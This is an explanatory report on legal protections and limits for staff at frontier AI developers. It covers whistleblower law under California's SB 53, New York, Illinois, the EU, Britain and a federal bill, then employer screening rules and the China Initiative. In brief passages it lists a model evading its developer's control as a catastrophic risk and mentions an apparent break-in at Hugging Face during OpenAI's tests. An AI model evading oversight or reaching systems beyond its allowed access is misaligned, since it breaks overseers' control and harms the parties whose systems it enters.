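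- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Lawful federal government activities, a fall in the value of a company's shares, and harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere don't count.

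These limits produce some odd results. A tester who finds that a model could shut down a region's hospitals in an autonomous attack can report the danger. But if she finds that the model could do the same damage under a criminal's close direction, the danger falls outside the definition, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. She could still report the developer if it had broken a promise in its safety framework to prevent such misuse.

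An earlier draft protected all employees of a developer but set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Lawmakers later lowered the threshold to more than 50 and limited the protection to covered employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments.

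### Whom to tell, and what the law offers after retaliation

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't protect a report to a journalist or a post on social media, even if the danger is imminent.

Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The rest of the law suggests California's, since it requires the Attorney General to send an annual report to the state legislature and the governor. The distinction hardly matters in practice, because the US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. It matters more whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", which is also uncertain. Until a court decides, an employee who wants to brief a senator is safer also reporting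 to a federal agency.

A covered employee can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Senate committee's analysis describes an existing duty to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The Institute for Law & AI's criticism that the law's external channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore only partly right for the hotline. Protection is weaker after the initial review because the Attorney General may pass the caller's report to other agencies, though the public can't obtain it under the state's records law.

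If the developer retaliates, for example by dismissing the employee, she can sue. She first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether refusing it would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal.

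It is less certain what money a successful employee can recover. SB 53 provides for attorney's fees but doesn't mention back pay or compensatory damages, and Luskin expects litigation over the question. The Institute for Law & AI thinks damages would be available, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other state laws in place. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a large developer.

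### The company's own deadlines

SB 53 requires the developer to report critical safety incidents, so an engineer who hears about one doesn't break the law if the company misses its deadline. The table compares the main deadlines, with the European ones taken from Kodama and Chen's summary of the EU's Code of Practice.

| Rule | What the company must report | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
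| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A safety incident | The state | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | European AI Office | 2 days |
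| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | European AI Office | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | European AI Office | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | European AI Office | 15 days |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice, and the definitions treat stolen weights differently. The definition used to identify covered employees includes a theft that causes property loss, but the one that sets the company's reporting duty covers a theft only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a spy copies the weights and nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report it to California, while a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to tell the AI Office.

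An employee who thinks the company has missed a deadline should ask the legal team whether it has reported the incident. She needs reasonable cause to believe that it hasn't, and a refusal to answer would help establish it. The Institute for Law & AI expects this rule to encourage companies to tell staff about the reports they make.

Any member of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. A contractor can therefore use the reporting form, but the form gives her no protection from retaliation. The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

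### New York and Illinois

RAISE appears to have no whistleblower section, so staff in New York would rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than California's protections. Section 740 covers employees, former employees and individual independent contractors. They can report a suspected violation of the law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the danger does not have to involve a minimum number of deaths.

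Unlike California's law, Section 740 normally requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step in some cases, including when the danger is imminent and serious, or when she reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence. RAISE will give her more violations to report, because a developer that ignores its duties under it will be breaking state law.

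Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who tell a government body, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Good faith here means an honest belief, which is easier to show than the reasonable cause that SB 53 requires. Staff in Illinois should also check SB 315, the state's measure on frontier AI, for any further rights specific to AI workers.

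### The European Union and Britain

The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It requires member states to protect people who learn about a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who work for a developer's contractors and suppliers. A red-teamer employed by an agency in Dublin therefore has much better protection than a counterpart in San Francisco.

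A whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe her information is true and concerns a breach of the rules. She can go straight to an authority without telling her employer. Under some conditions she can also go public, for example when she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent danger. If her employer dismisses her after a report, it has to prove it had another reason. The directive works through national laws, so procedures and penalties differ between countries.

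The directive protects reports of breaches, so it can cover less than New York's law when a danger is not yet illegal. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap for its signatories, who promise not to retaliate against "any person" who gives an authority information about systemic risks from their models, if that person learned it while working for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. This wording includes contractors, but a promise under a voluntary code may be harder to enforce than a statute.

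The AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, runs an online whistleblower tool that lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through the same system. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might turn to Europe if no expert office exists at home. Doing so from the United States is risky because SB 53 lists no foreign authority as a recipient. American trade-secret immunity, described below, doesn't cover reports to foreign officials either, and sending controlled technical details to Brussels could count as an export.

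British law protects "workers", a category that includes many agency staff, when they report a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The worker must reasonably believe that the information shows one of these and that reporting it is in the public interest. Workers can report to their employer or to the regulator that the law designates for the subject.

### The federal bill

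No federal law specifically protects people who report dangers from AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would bar retaliation against people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), these vulnerabilities are failures that could let someone steal or hack certain AI technology, or let a foreign entity acquire it. The bill would therefore cover reports of lax control of model weights before anyone has stolen them, which SB 53 largely leaves out.

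In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say the most important feature of the AI whistleblower bill is its protection for reports about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They note that federal law has used this standard for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

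Accounts differ slightly on whom the bill covers. Legal 500 and Luskin write that it covers independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues present contractors as an addition in a later amendment to the annual defence bill. A contractor should read whatever version passes, particularly if she works for an agency and isn't strictly "independent".

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it had not passed by early November 2026. In late September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee is responsible for the bill, and only one of its 23 members has cosponsored it, according to Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in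 support.

Congress could also pass whistleblower protections through two other bills. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Negotiators are still working on the final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, and it is unclear whether the amendment will survive. The Great American AI Act, a House draft, also includes whistleblower protections. For three years, it would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If that block covered SB 53's transparency rules, many of the violations that California staff can now report would no longer be violations.

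### What a confidentiality agreement can't forbid

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI released former staff from most of these promises after press coverage.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The next month, whistleblowers sent a complaint about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their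 right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected staff who made lawful disclosures.

In California, SB 53 now bars a developer from making or enforcing a contract that stops a covered employee from making a protected report, either about a catastrophic danger or under section 1102.5. A developer can still ask the employee not to discuss the same facts with a newspaper. SB 53 gives contractors and evaluators no equivalent right, so they depend on two older federal rules.

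The SEC's rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule protects contractors as well as employees and applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements that let staff contact regulators but made them give up any reward for doing so. The rule helps with an AI safety concern only if investors are involved, for example when a developer tells investors that its model weights are secure and its staff know they are not.

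At listed developers, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects people who report suspected shareholder fraud from retaliation. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors. A data vendor's employee who works on a project for Google or Meta could therefore have a federal claim if she faces retaliation for reporting securities fraud, even though SB 53 does not protect her.

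The other older rule is part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It gives people, including contractors, immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or attorney's fees under the act from the worker who signed the agreement.

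The immunity applies only to reports of a suspected violation, so a covered employee who reports a lawful but catastrophic danger has to rely on SB 53 instead. It covers trade-secret claims but doesn't mention claims for breach of contract. It also doesn't permit anyone to break into a folder to get evidence. Someone with sensitive documents should see her own lawyer before she copies or sends anything. Kodama and Chen give the same advice about disclosures generally and note that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations.

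### Classified information

None of these rules lets a person send classified information to an ordinary hotline. Federal law overrides SB 53, and so does a developer's contract with a federal body where the contract strictly conflicts with SB 53. The EU directive does not affect national rules on classified information. Giving classified material to a journalist, or to an official without the right clearance, can be a serious crime even if the concern is justified.

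An engineer with a security clearance can take a classified concern to the relevant agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog whose staff include people with clearances. Intelligence contractors can also use a legal procedure to bring an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees of Congress through an inspector general. The engineer should leave classified details out of the first contact and ask how to deliver them securely. The facility security officer works for the company, so may be a poor choice for a complaint about it.

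For unclassified concerns, two statutes protect employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or a violation of law related to a federal contract. Employees can report to recipients including inspectors general, members of Congress and a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. One of the statutes excludes some intelligence work. An uncleared researcher at a lab with a Pentagon contract may therefore already have a federal right that most AI staff lack.

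### Two people who learn of the same leak

Suppose a tester at a San Francisco developer messages a friend outside the company his login to a model that has no safeguards. Two people see the messages: a security engineer employed by the developer, and a contractor who tests models there full-time but is employed by a staffing agency. No classified information is involved.

Both should tell the developer's security team at once so that it can close the account, but neither has a general legal duty to report to a government authority.

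If the engineer wants to report, section 1102.5 protects her report to the security team and to the FBI, because she can reasonably suspect a violation of trade-secret or computer-access law. She is probably also a covered employee under SB 53. But if she reports a catastrophic danger, the developer may answer that SB 53 covers dangers from its own "activities", not from one employee's misconduct. She could reply that controlling access is part of how the developer stores and uses the model. That reply is much stronger if the company learns of the leak and leaves the login open, or if it had promised tight access controls in its published framework.

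Section 1102.5 forbids the contractor's agency to punish her for going to the FBI. It less clearly protects her for telling the developer's security team, because it covers reports to people with authority over her or to another employee who can investigate, and the security team works for another company. The biggest threat to her is that the developer will end her placement. To sue the developer, she would have to show that it was also her employer. Its managers direct her work every day, which supports her case, but she can't be sure of winning.

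One federal criminal law covers both staff and contractors. It prohibits interfering with someone's job in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime, and the penalty is up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, so the law may deter a manager from retaliating but may not compensate a contractor who suffers retaliation.

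| Route | Engineer | Agency contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's security team | Protected if she reasonably suspects a violation | Protection uncertain |
| FBI | Protected | Protected from the agency; uncertain against the developer |
| California's Attorney General, about a danger that breaks no law | Protected if she is a covered employee and her belief is reasonable | Not protected unless she counts as the developer's employee |
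| SEC, if the company has misled investors about security | No agreement can stop her | No agreement can stop her |
| European AI Office | No protection under SB 53 | No protection under SB 53 |
| Journalist | No protection under SB 53 | No protection under SB 53 |

The developer's own duty to report is separate. In California, the leak is not a critical safety incident unless it leads to one of the listed harms, so the 15-day deadline may never apply. If the developer has signed the EU Code, it should consider whether the leak is a serious cybersecurity breach that it must report within five days.

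The contractor would have better protection in New York or Dublin. Section 740 would cover her in New York if she worked for the developer as an individual contractor, and the directive would cover her in Dublin as an agency employee.

### Should the protection be wider?

Critics of SB 53 object to its standard of belief and its list of protected staff. Luskin argues that whistleblower laws normally require only good faith, and that a worker can't easily show a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties. She expects companies to fight over each phrase in court, at great cost to the employee.

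The complaint about the standard of belief is the weaker one. The Institute for Law & AI, which criticises much else in the law, considers "reasonable cause to believe" friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. The bigger problem is the scale of danger that a whistleblower must reasonably believe exists. On the wording of the law, a danger to 49 people isn't enough. But AI risks are new and hard to quantify, and a researcher may be sure that a model is dangerous without being able to say whether an accident would hurt 30 people or 300. Careful scientists may be the most likely to stay silent, because they know how uncertain their estimates are.

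Sayidali and colleagues doubt, for example, that current law would clearly have protected an employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests and warned a government body. Under the "substantial and specific" standard, she would have had to show a serious danger but would not have had to estimate the number of victims.

A narrow law has some advantages. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that people responsible for these risks are likely to make better-informed reports. Hearing from only a small group also suits an Attorney General's office with little experience of AI. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a leading lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns, though they don't give the sample size. The office might miss an important report if thousands of employees could report any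 worrying behaviour by a chatbot.

Developers also have legitimate secrets. A report about testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons may include the model's dangerous answers, and someone caught stealing secrets could claim to be a whistleblower. A high threshold for outside reporting gives companies some assurance that staff won't send out such material over an ordinary disagreement about a product launch.

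These arguments support limiting who can receive reports more than limiting which staff are protected. SB 53 already protects external reports of catastrophic danger only when they go to government authorities, which keeps secrets safe whether the person reporting is a safety researcher or a contractor. And the people who notice an insider's misuse are often those who share a login or a desk with him, regardless of job title. California could protect them without protecting reports to the press. The case for a high threshold is stronger, because an official who receives a report of a lawful danger may have no power to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law.

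Even under a wider law, employees would still have to prove that a dismissal was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof would help someone in her position, but an objection to a product launch would rarely concern what the law defines as a catastrophic risk.

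## What employers may not ask, and how answers may be used

An American employer can usually ask its staff anything unless a law forbids the question, regulates how the employer seeks the answer, or stops it from acting on what it learns. A European employer needs a legal basis before it collects the answer. In both places, the limits mostly cover questions a security team would like to ask, such as those about employees' personal contacts, beliefs and health.

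### Outside investigators and the right to a copy

In California, a developer may have an outside firm look into a candidate's foreign ties if the candidate agrees in writing. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) covers reports that an employer buys from an outside firm about someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. The employer's notice must give the purpose of the report, the firm's contact details, and the nature and scope of the investigation, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*. If the candidate wants a copy, the employer must send one within three business days of receiving the report, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.16*.

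Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argues that these rights in effect prevent companies from checking staff for foreign influence. He told senators that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage. He wants Congress to override the state law.

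He has a point about routine screening. If an investigator finds that a candidate's sponsor is a front for a foreign intelligence service, the copy tells the candidate, and perhaps the service, how much the company knows. But ICRAA leaves employers more room than the testimony suggests:

- The company can ask the candidate directly. A form that he fills in himself is not an investigator's report.
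- Its own security staff can do the research. They then have to hand over any public records they collect, which FindLaw defines as records of arrests, indictments, convictions, civil court actions, tax liens and unpaid judgments.
- If the employer already suspects the person of wrongdoing or misconduct, the duties to give notice, get permission and send a copy do not apply, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows.
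- A person who inspects the investigator's file may not learn every source. The 2009 edition of the code on Justia let the firm withhold some of them.

A foreign friend or a degree from a Chinese university is not misconduct, so neither would justify a secret report. ICRAA therefore blocks secret outside investigations of people nobody suspects of wrongdoing. These people also have the best claim to see and correct a report, because investigators confuse people with similar names and misread old affiliations.

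An employer that breaks the rules, even through a paperwork mistake, owes the person actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal costs, under Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010). The $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions. A 2019 bill recorded by LegiPlex called the law ambiguous on whether an employer needs new permission for each later check, so a developer that plans repeat checks should ask for permission each time.

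The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies. It gives people notice, access and a chance to correct errors, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw. Before an employer rejects someone because of an outside firm's report, it must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. Only federal agencies can use the act's exception for national security investigations. So if Congress overrode ICRAA and changed nothing else, a candidate whom a developer rejected over an outside firm's report would still be entitled to see it. Lyons does not mention this in his proposal.

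Just Security suggests two other solutions. Congress could override the state's procedures only for a few defined AI roles. Or the government could do the vetting under its June 2026 memorandum, keep the sensitive details and give the developer only a recommendation. This would protect the government's sources, but neither the employee nor the developer could tell whether the recommendation was based on a mistake.

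### Politics and private life

The form should not ask, "Which political parties or causes do you support, here or abroad?" Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or influence them by threatening dismissal. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court interpreted "political activity" to include campaigning for a cause. The statutes don't ban the question itself, but if an employer asks it and later dismisses someone, that person can use the question as evidence against the employer.

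The developer only needs to ask whether anyone pays or instructs the employee on behalf of a foreign government or party. A researcher who marches for slower AI development can answer no. If a foreign ministry pays her to organise the march, she has to say so, and the employer can act on the payment without judging the cause.

California's protection for other lawful conduct is limited. The Labor Code lets the state's Labor Commissioner take up claims by people whose employer punished them for lawful activity outside working hours and away from its premises. Appeal courts have held that this only helps employees enforce rights they already have under other laws. Employers can therefore still ask about second jobs.

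The state constitution's right to privacy also binds private employers, so it limits questions such as "Where did you go on holiday, and with whom?" Courts weigh the intrusion against the employer's reason for it. A developer might justify asking someone who can copy model weights whether he took a work device abroad, but would find it hard to justify asking who shared his hotel room.

### Talking to colleagues and organising

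A security team should not ask staff, "Have you discussed the company's safety practices with colleagues or signed a joint letter about them?" The team might want to know in advance who is planning another open letter like the one in the previous section, in which staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to their confidentiality agreements.

The National Labor Relations Act, a federal law, protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer's questions about such activity can be unlawful coercion, depending on who asks, why, and what the employee has reason to fear. The act excludes supervisors and independent contractors, so a supervisor or freelance tester who signs a letter about working conditions has less protection than an employed engineer who signs it.

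It is less clear when concern about AI counts as a working condition. Confidentiality agreements are a term of employment, so staff who send a letter about them have a strong claim to protection. Staff who wrote only to ask the company to delay a model because of its danger to the public would have a weaker claim. They could strengthen it by connecting the danger to their own work, for example if they had to run hazardous tests without enough supervision.

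None of this protects a person who gives a competitor the company's secrets. An employer can ask on a form whether someone has given confidential information to an outsider without permission, as long as the question excludes legally protected reports. The employer should not treat complaints about management as a sign of insider risk.

### Health

A private developer that copied the security-clearance rules on reporting addiction treatment and colleagues' mental health would probably break the Americans with Disabilities Act, which applies to employers with 15 or more staff. The act sets a different limit at each stage of employment:

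| Stage | "Have you had treatment for depression or addiction?" |
|---|---|
| Before a job offer | No |
| After an offer, before work starts | Federal law allows it if the employer asks everyone entering the same kind of job; California also requires a job-related reason |
| During employment | Only if the question is job-related and the business needs the answer, usually because of something the employer has observed |

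Under the last row, an employer can still respond to behaviour. If an administrator makes several dangerous errors in a week and seems confused, the employer can suspend her access at once and may be able to require a medical examination limited to her fitness for the work. But if one administrator has a breakdown, the employer can't respond by asking every administrator about therapy.

Federal guidance treats asking co-workers about someone's disability the same as asking the person. A peer-report form should therefore cover what a colleague did, such as sharing a password or threatening to delete data, and should not request a diagnosis. Employers have to keep medical answers in a separate confidential file, so those answers don't belong in an insider-risk database.

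### Lie detectors

The CIA routinely asks people to take polygraph tests about their foreign contacts, but most private companies can't legally do so. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits private employers, with a few exemptions, from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test.

Government employers are exempt. Federal agencies can also test the staff of some defence, intelligence and FBI contractors as part of counterintelligence work. That exemption belongs to the agency, so a developer with a Pentagon contract can't use it to run its own tests. Some security firms and drug manufacturers have limited exemptions too.

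The exemption most relevant to an AI developer covers investigations of a particular loss, including theft and industrial espionage. Suppose someone copies a model's weights. The developer can ask an employee to take a polygraph only if he had access to the weights and the developer reasonably suspects he was involved. Access shared by the whole infrastructure team would not be enough to justify that suspicion. At least 48 hours before the test, the developer must give him a written explanation of his access and the basis for its suspicion.

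An employee can refuse the test, and the employer may not dismiss him for refusing or failing it without other evidence. California forbids private employers to demand a test, and lets them request one only if they tell the person in writing about the right to refuse. Because of these conditions, a developer will usually learn more from its logs than from a test.

### The European starting point

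The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, gives six legal bases for using personal data: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests. Consent is a poor basis for asking employees for details of their foreign contacts, although American companies often choose consent because it seems the most respectful option.

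Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and people can withdraw it at any time. An employee who expects to lose a project if she refuses has not chosen freely. If she can refuse without consequences, the form is useless for security, because anyone with something to hide would refuse.

The other bases are narrower than they look. The contract basis covers what the employer must know to carry out the contract, such as bank details for wages. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from European or national law (British law in Britain), so an order from Washington does not qualify. Most developers will have to rely on legitimate interests, which requires three things:

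1. The employer has a real and lawful interest, such as preventing the theft of weights.
2. It needs the data for that purpose and could not manage with less.
3. The employee's interests and rights do not outweigh the employer's.

The employer should record its reasoning before it sends out the form, because employees can object later and regulators can ask to see the record. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds a separate legal basis for using data when necessary to safeguard national security or to detect or prevent crime. Under that basis, the employer doesn't have to weigh its interests against those of its employees, but it must still show that the use is necessary.

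Stricter rules protect sensitive data, including ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation. An employer needs a further exception to use such data, and legitimate interests is not one. Asking someone to name their spouse or partner can fall under these rules. In a 2022 case about conflict-of-interest declarations by Lithuanian officials, the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules applied to publishing a partner's name because it could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation. The case concerned online publication, which is more intrusive than a locked company file, but a list of names, nationalities and relationships can also indirectly reveal ethnicity or religion.

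A private employer can use criminal records only where European or national law authorises it, so "Have you ever been arrested?" is unsafe as a standard question.

These rules share a principle of proportionality. A question can be lawful when put to five people who can export model weights but unlawful when put to 500 who can't. An employer should also consider whether a less intrusive measure would work as well. For example, if a second administrator has to approve every transfer of weights, the employer has less need to know about the first administrator's relatives.

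### One form in three cities

Suppose a developer has its head office in San Francisco and staff in London and Paris. Its lawyers draft one foreign-contacts form for everyone with sensitive access. In the first draft, staff must list all "close contacts who are foreign nationals", political memberships and arrests, and sign under "I consent". A head office in California would count the British government and nearly everyone the London staff know as "foreign".

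The table shows roughly how the draft would need to change.

| Part of the form | San Francisco | London | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work or funding from a foreign state | Keep | Keep; define which states and bodies the employer means | Keep for roles where the answer has a direct and necessary link to the job |
| Friends and relatives | Replace the list with a question about money, instructions, pressure or requests for secrets | The same, with a written assessment of why the role justifies it | The same; a candidate may decline to answer an irrelevant question |
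| Political membership | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Criminal matters | Convictions only, after a conditional offer; no arrests that ended without a conviction, unless a case is pending | If the role justifies it, a basic check, which shows unspent convictions | If the role justifies it, look at the person's official extract and don't keep a copy |
| Signature | "I have received the privacy notice"; separate permission for an outside investigator | "I have received the privacy notice" | The same, in French |
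| Before launch | Check that everyone in the role gets the same questions | Assess the effect on privacy | Assess the effect on privacy and consult any works council with the power to be consulted |

The French column is stricter because the Labour Code limits questions to those that help the employer judge a person's ability to do the job. An undeclared salary from a foreign ministry bears on whether someone can be trusted with model weights, but having a brother in Beirut matters only if somebody is using him to put pressure on the employee.

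The London and Paris offices also need a lawful way to send answers to California. The developer can avoid most of the difficulty by keeping the forms in Europe and sending head office only the decision, such as "approved, with no access to project X". All three offices have to follow the laws against nationality and national-origin discrimination. An earlier section covers the US law.

In all three offices, the question that replaces the list of friends and relatives could begin, "Has anyone outside the company asked you for confidential information, or put pressure on you or your family to get it?"

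### After the employer has the answers

California and Europe both restrict how employers can use answers they lawfully obtain. Since January 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has covered the staff of large businesses. These employers must tell staff why they are collecting information and how long they expect to keep it, and may use it only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate. Staff can ask to see and correct the information their employer holds, subject to exceptions. The GDPR has similar rules.

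An engineer who declares an investment so that the company can check for a conflict has not agreed to let her manager use that information when setting her bonus. The people who assess outside ties need to read the declaration, but her manager usually needs to know only the result, such as "takes no part in choosing chip suppliers". The security team may need the details for an investigation. Recording who opens the file, and why, discourages people from reading it out of curiosity.

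Old answers become misleading as well as intrusive. If a file gives no end date for a foreign grant that ended in 2019, a reader in 2026 may mistake it for a current tie. Corrections should add the date and the reason for the change rather than overwrite the entry, because overwriting could hide evidence in a later dispute.

The worst misuse is to search someone's disclosures because she has become inconvenient. Suppose a researcher declares unpaid work for a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI laws, and the company approves it. A year later she argues in a meeting that a model isn't ready for release. An executive then asks the ethics team for her file and announces that her role is a conflict of interest. The role is the same one the company approved, and only the executive's opinion of her has changed. The ethics team should refuse to reopen the approval unless it can identify a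 new fact, and it should check how the company treated other people with similar roles.

A form can also expose a whistleblower. An instruction to "list any contact with government officials or journalists" would force someone who had reported confidentially to a regulator to reveal the report or lie. In 2023 the SEC fined CBRE, a property company, $375,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff state that they had filed no complaint about it with a federal agency. A disclosure form that asked for the same information about possible securities violations would carry a similar risk. Because the European AI Office is a foreign public body to an American employer, a question about "foreign officials" could also cover reports made through the office's whistleblower tool.

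The form needs an explicit exception: "Do not list reports to a public authority, or conversations with your own lawyer, about possible wrongdoing or danger." The EU's whistleblower directive goes further by forbidding the people who handle a report from revealing the reporter's identity to anyone else without her explicit consent, with limited legal exceptions. A security team that compares declarations with an anonymous report to identify its author would defeat the purpose of that rule. If the employer punishes her after such a search, she may have the retaliation remedies described in the previous section, but her identity will already have been exposed.

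### The China Initiative

American authorities have treated missing disclosures by university researchers as possible crimes. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage, but in academia it mostly pursued researchers for failing to disclose Chinese affiliations, according to Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) in *Caught in the Crossfire*. They count about 150 academic scientists under open investigation and two dozen facing criminal charges.

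Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021. Prosecutors accused him of leaving Chinese ties out of a federal grant application. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. A year later, prosecutors dropped every charge. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts said in its *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins* (2022) that it could no longer prove its case because of new information about whether the alleged omissions had mattered to the grant review.

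Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the first professor charged under the initiative to go to trial, as CSET notes. Prosecutors said he had defrauded NASA by hiding contracts with a university in Beijing. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him. Thomas (2021), in *Judge Acquits Nanotechnologist as Pressure Mounts on DOJ China Initiative*, describes the evidence that undid the case:

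- The university's disclosure form gave payments above $10,000 as an example of what to declare. Hu's contracts paid about $4,700 a month and expected at least two months' work a year, which comes to $9,400.
- He had told contacts at a NASA laboratory about his Chinese collaborations. Officials there and at his university deleted the references from his application because of a rule against funding work with China.
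- Documents from both institutions suggested that the rule did not cover university staff.
- The FBI had begun with suspicions of espionage that proved unfounded, and kept investigating until it reached the funding rule.

Hu had still left the Beijing post off a CV and several university forms, and university officials testified that they would have expected to see it. An employer could reasonably have asked him to explain. But the judge found no proof that he meant to deceive NASA. By then Hu, a Canadian citizen, had lost his permission to work because of the arrest, and the university had dismissed him. It later reinstated him with tenure and gave him $300,000 to restart his research, according to Fox News.

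An AI developer can make the same mistakes on a smaller scale. Its form may give a dollar amount as an example and leave staff to guess whether smaller sums count. An employee may tell his manager about an outside role by email but forget to list it on the form. If the security team checks only the form, it will mistake the omission for concealment.

The department dropped the initiative's name in February 2022 but continued to scrutinize Chinese ties. In January 2026 the House of Representatives withdrew language that would have ordered a revival (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). By June, immigration lawyers and activists were describing a new crackdown (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). One California lawyer said the authorities had moved from criminal charges to less visible civil enforcement (NextShark, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China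 Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*).

### What the scientists said

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. The journal PNAS published the final version of their paper, *Caught in the crossfire*, in 2023.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
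| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (past and current grant holders only) | 45% |
| Felt afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Felt unwelcome in the United States | 35% |
| Wanted to contribute to American leadership in science | 89% |

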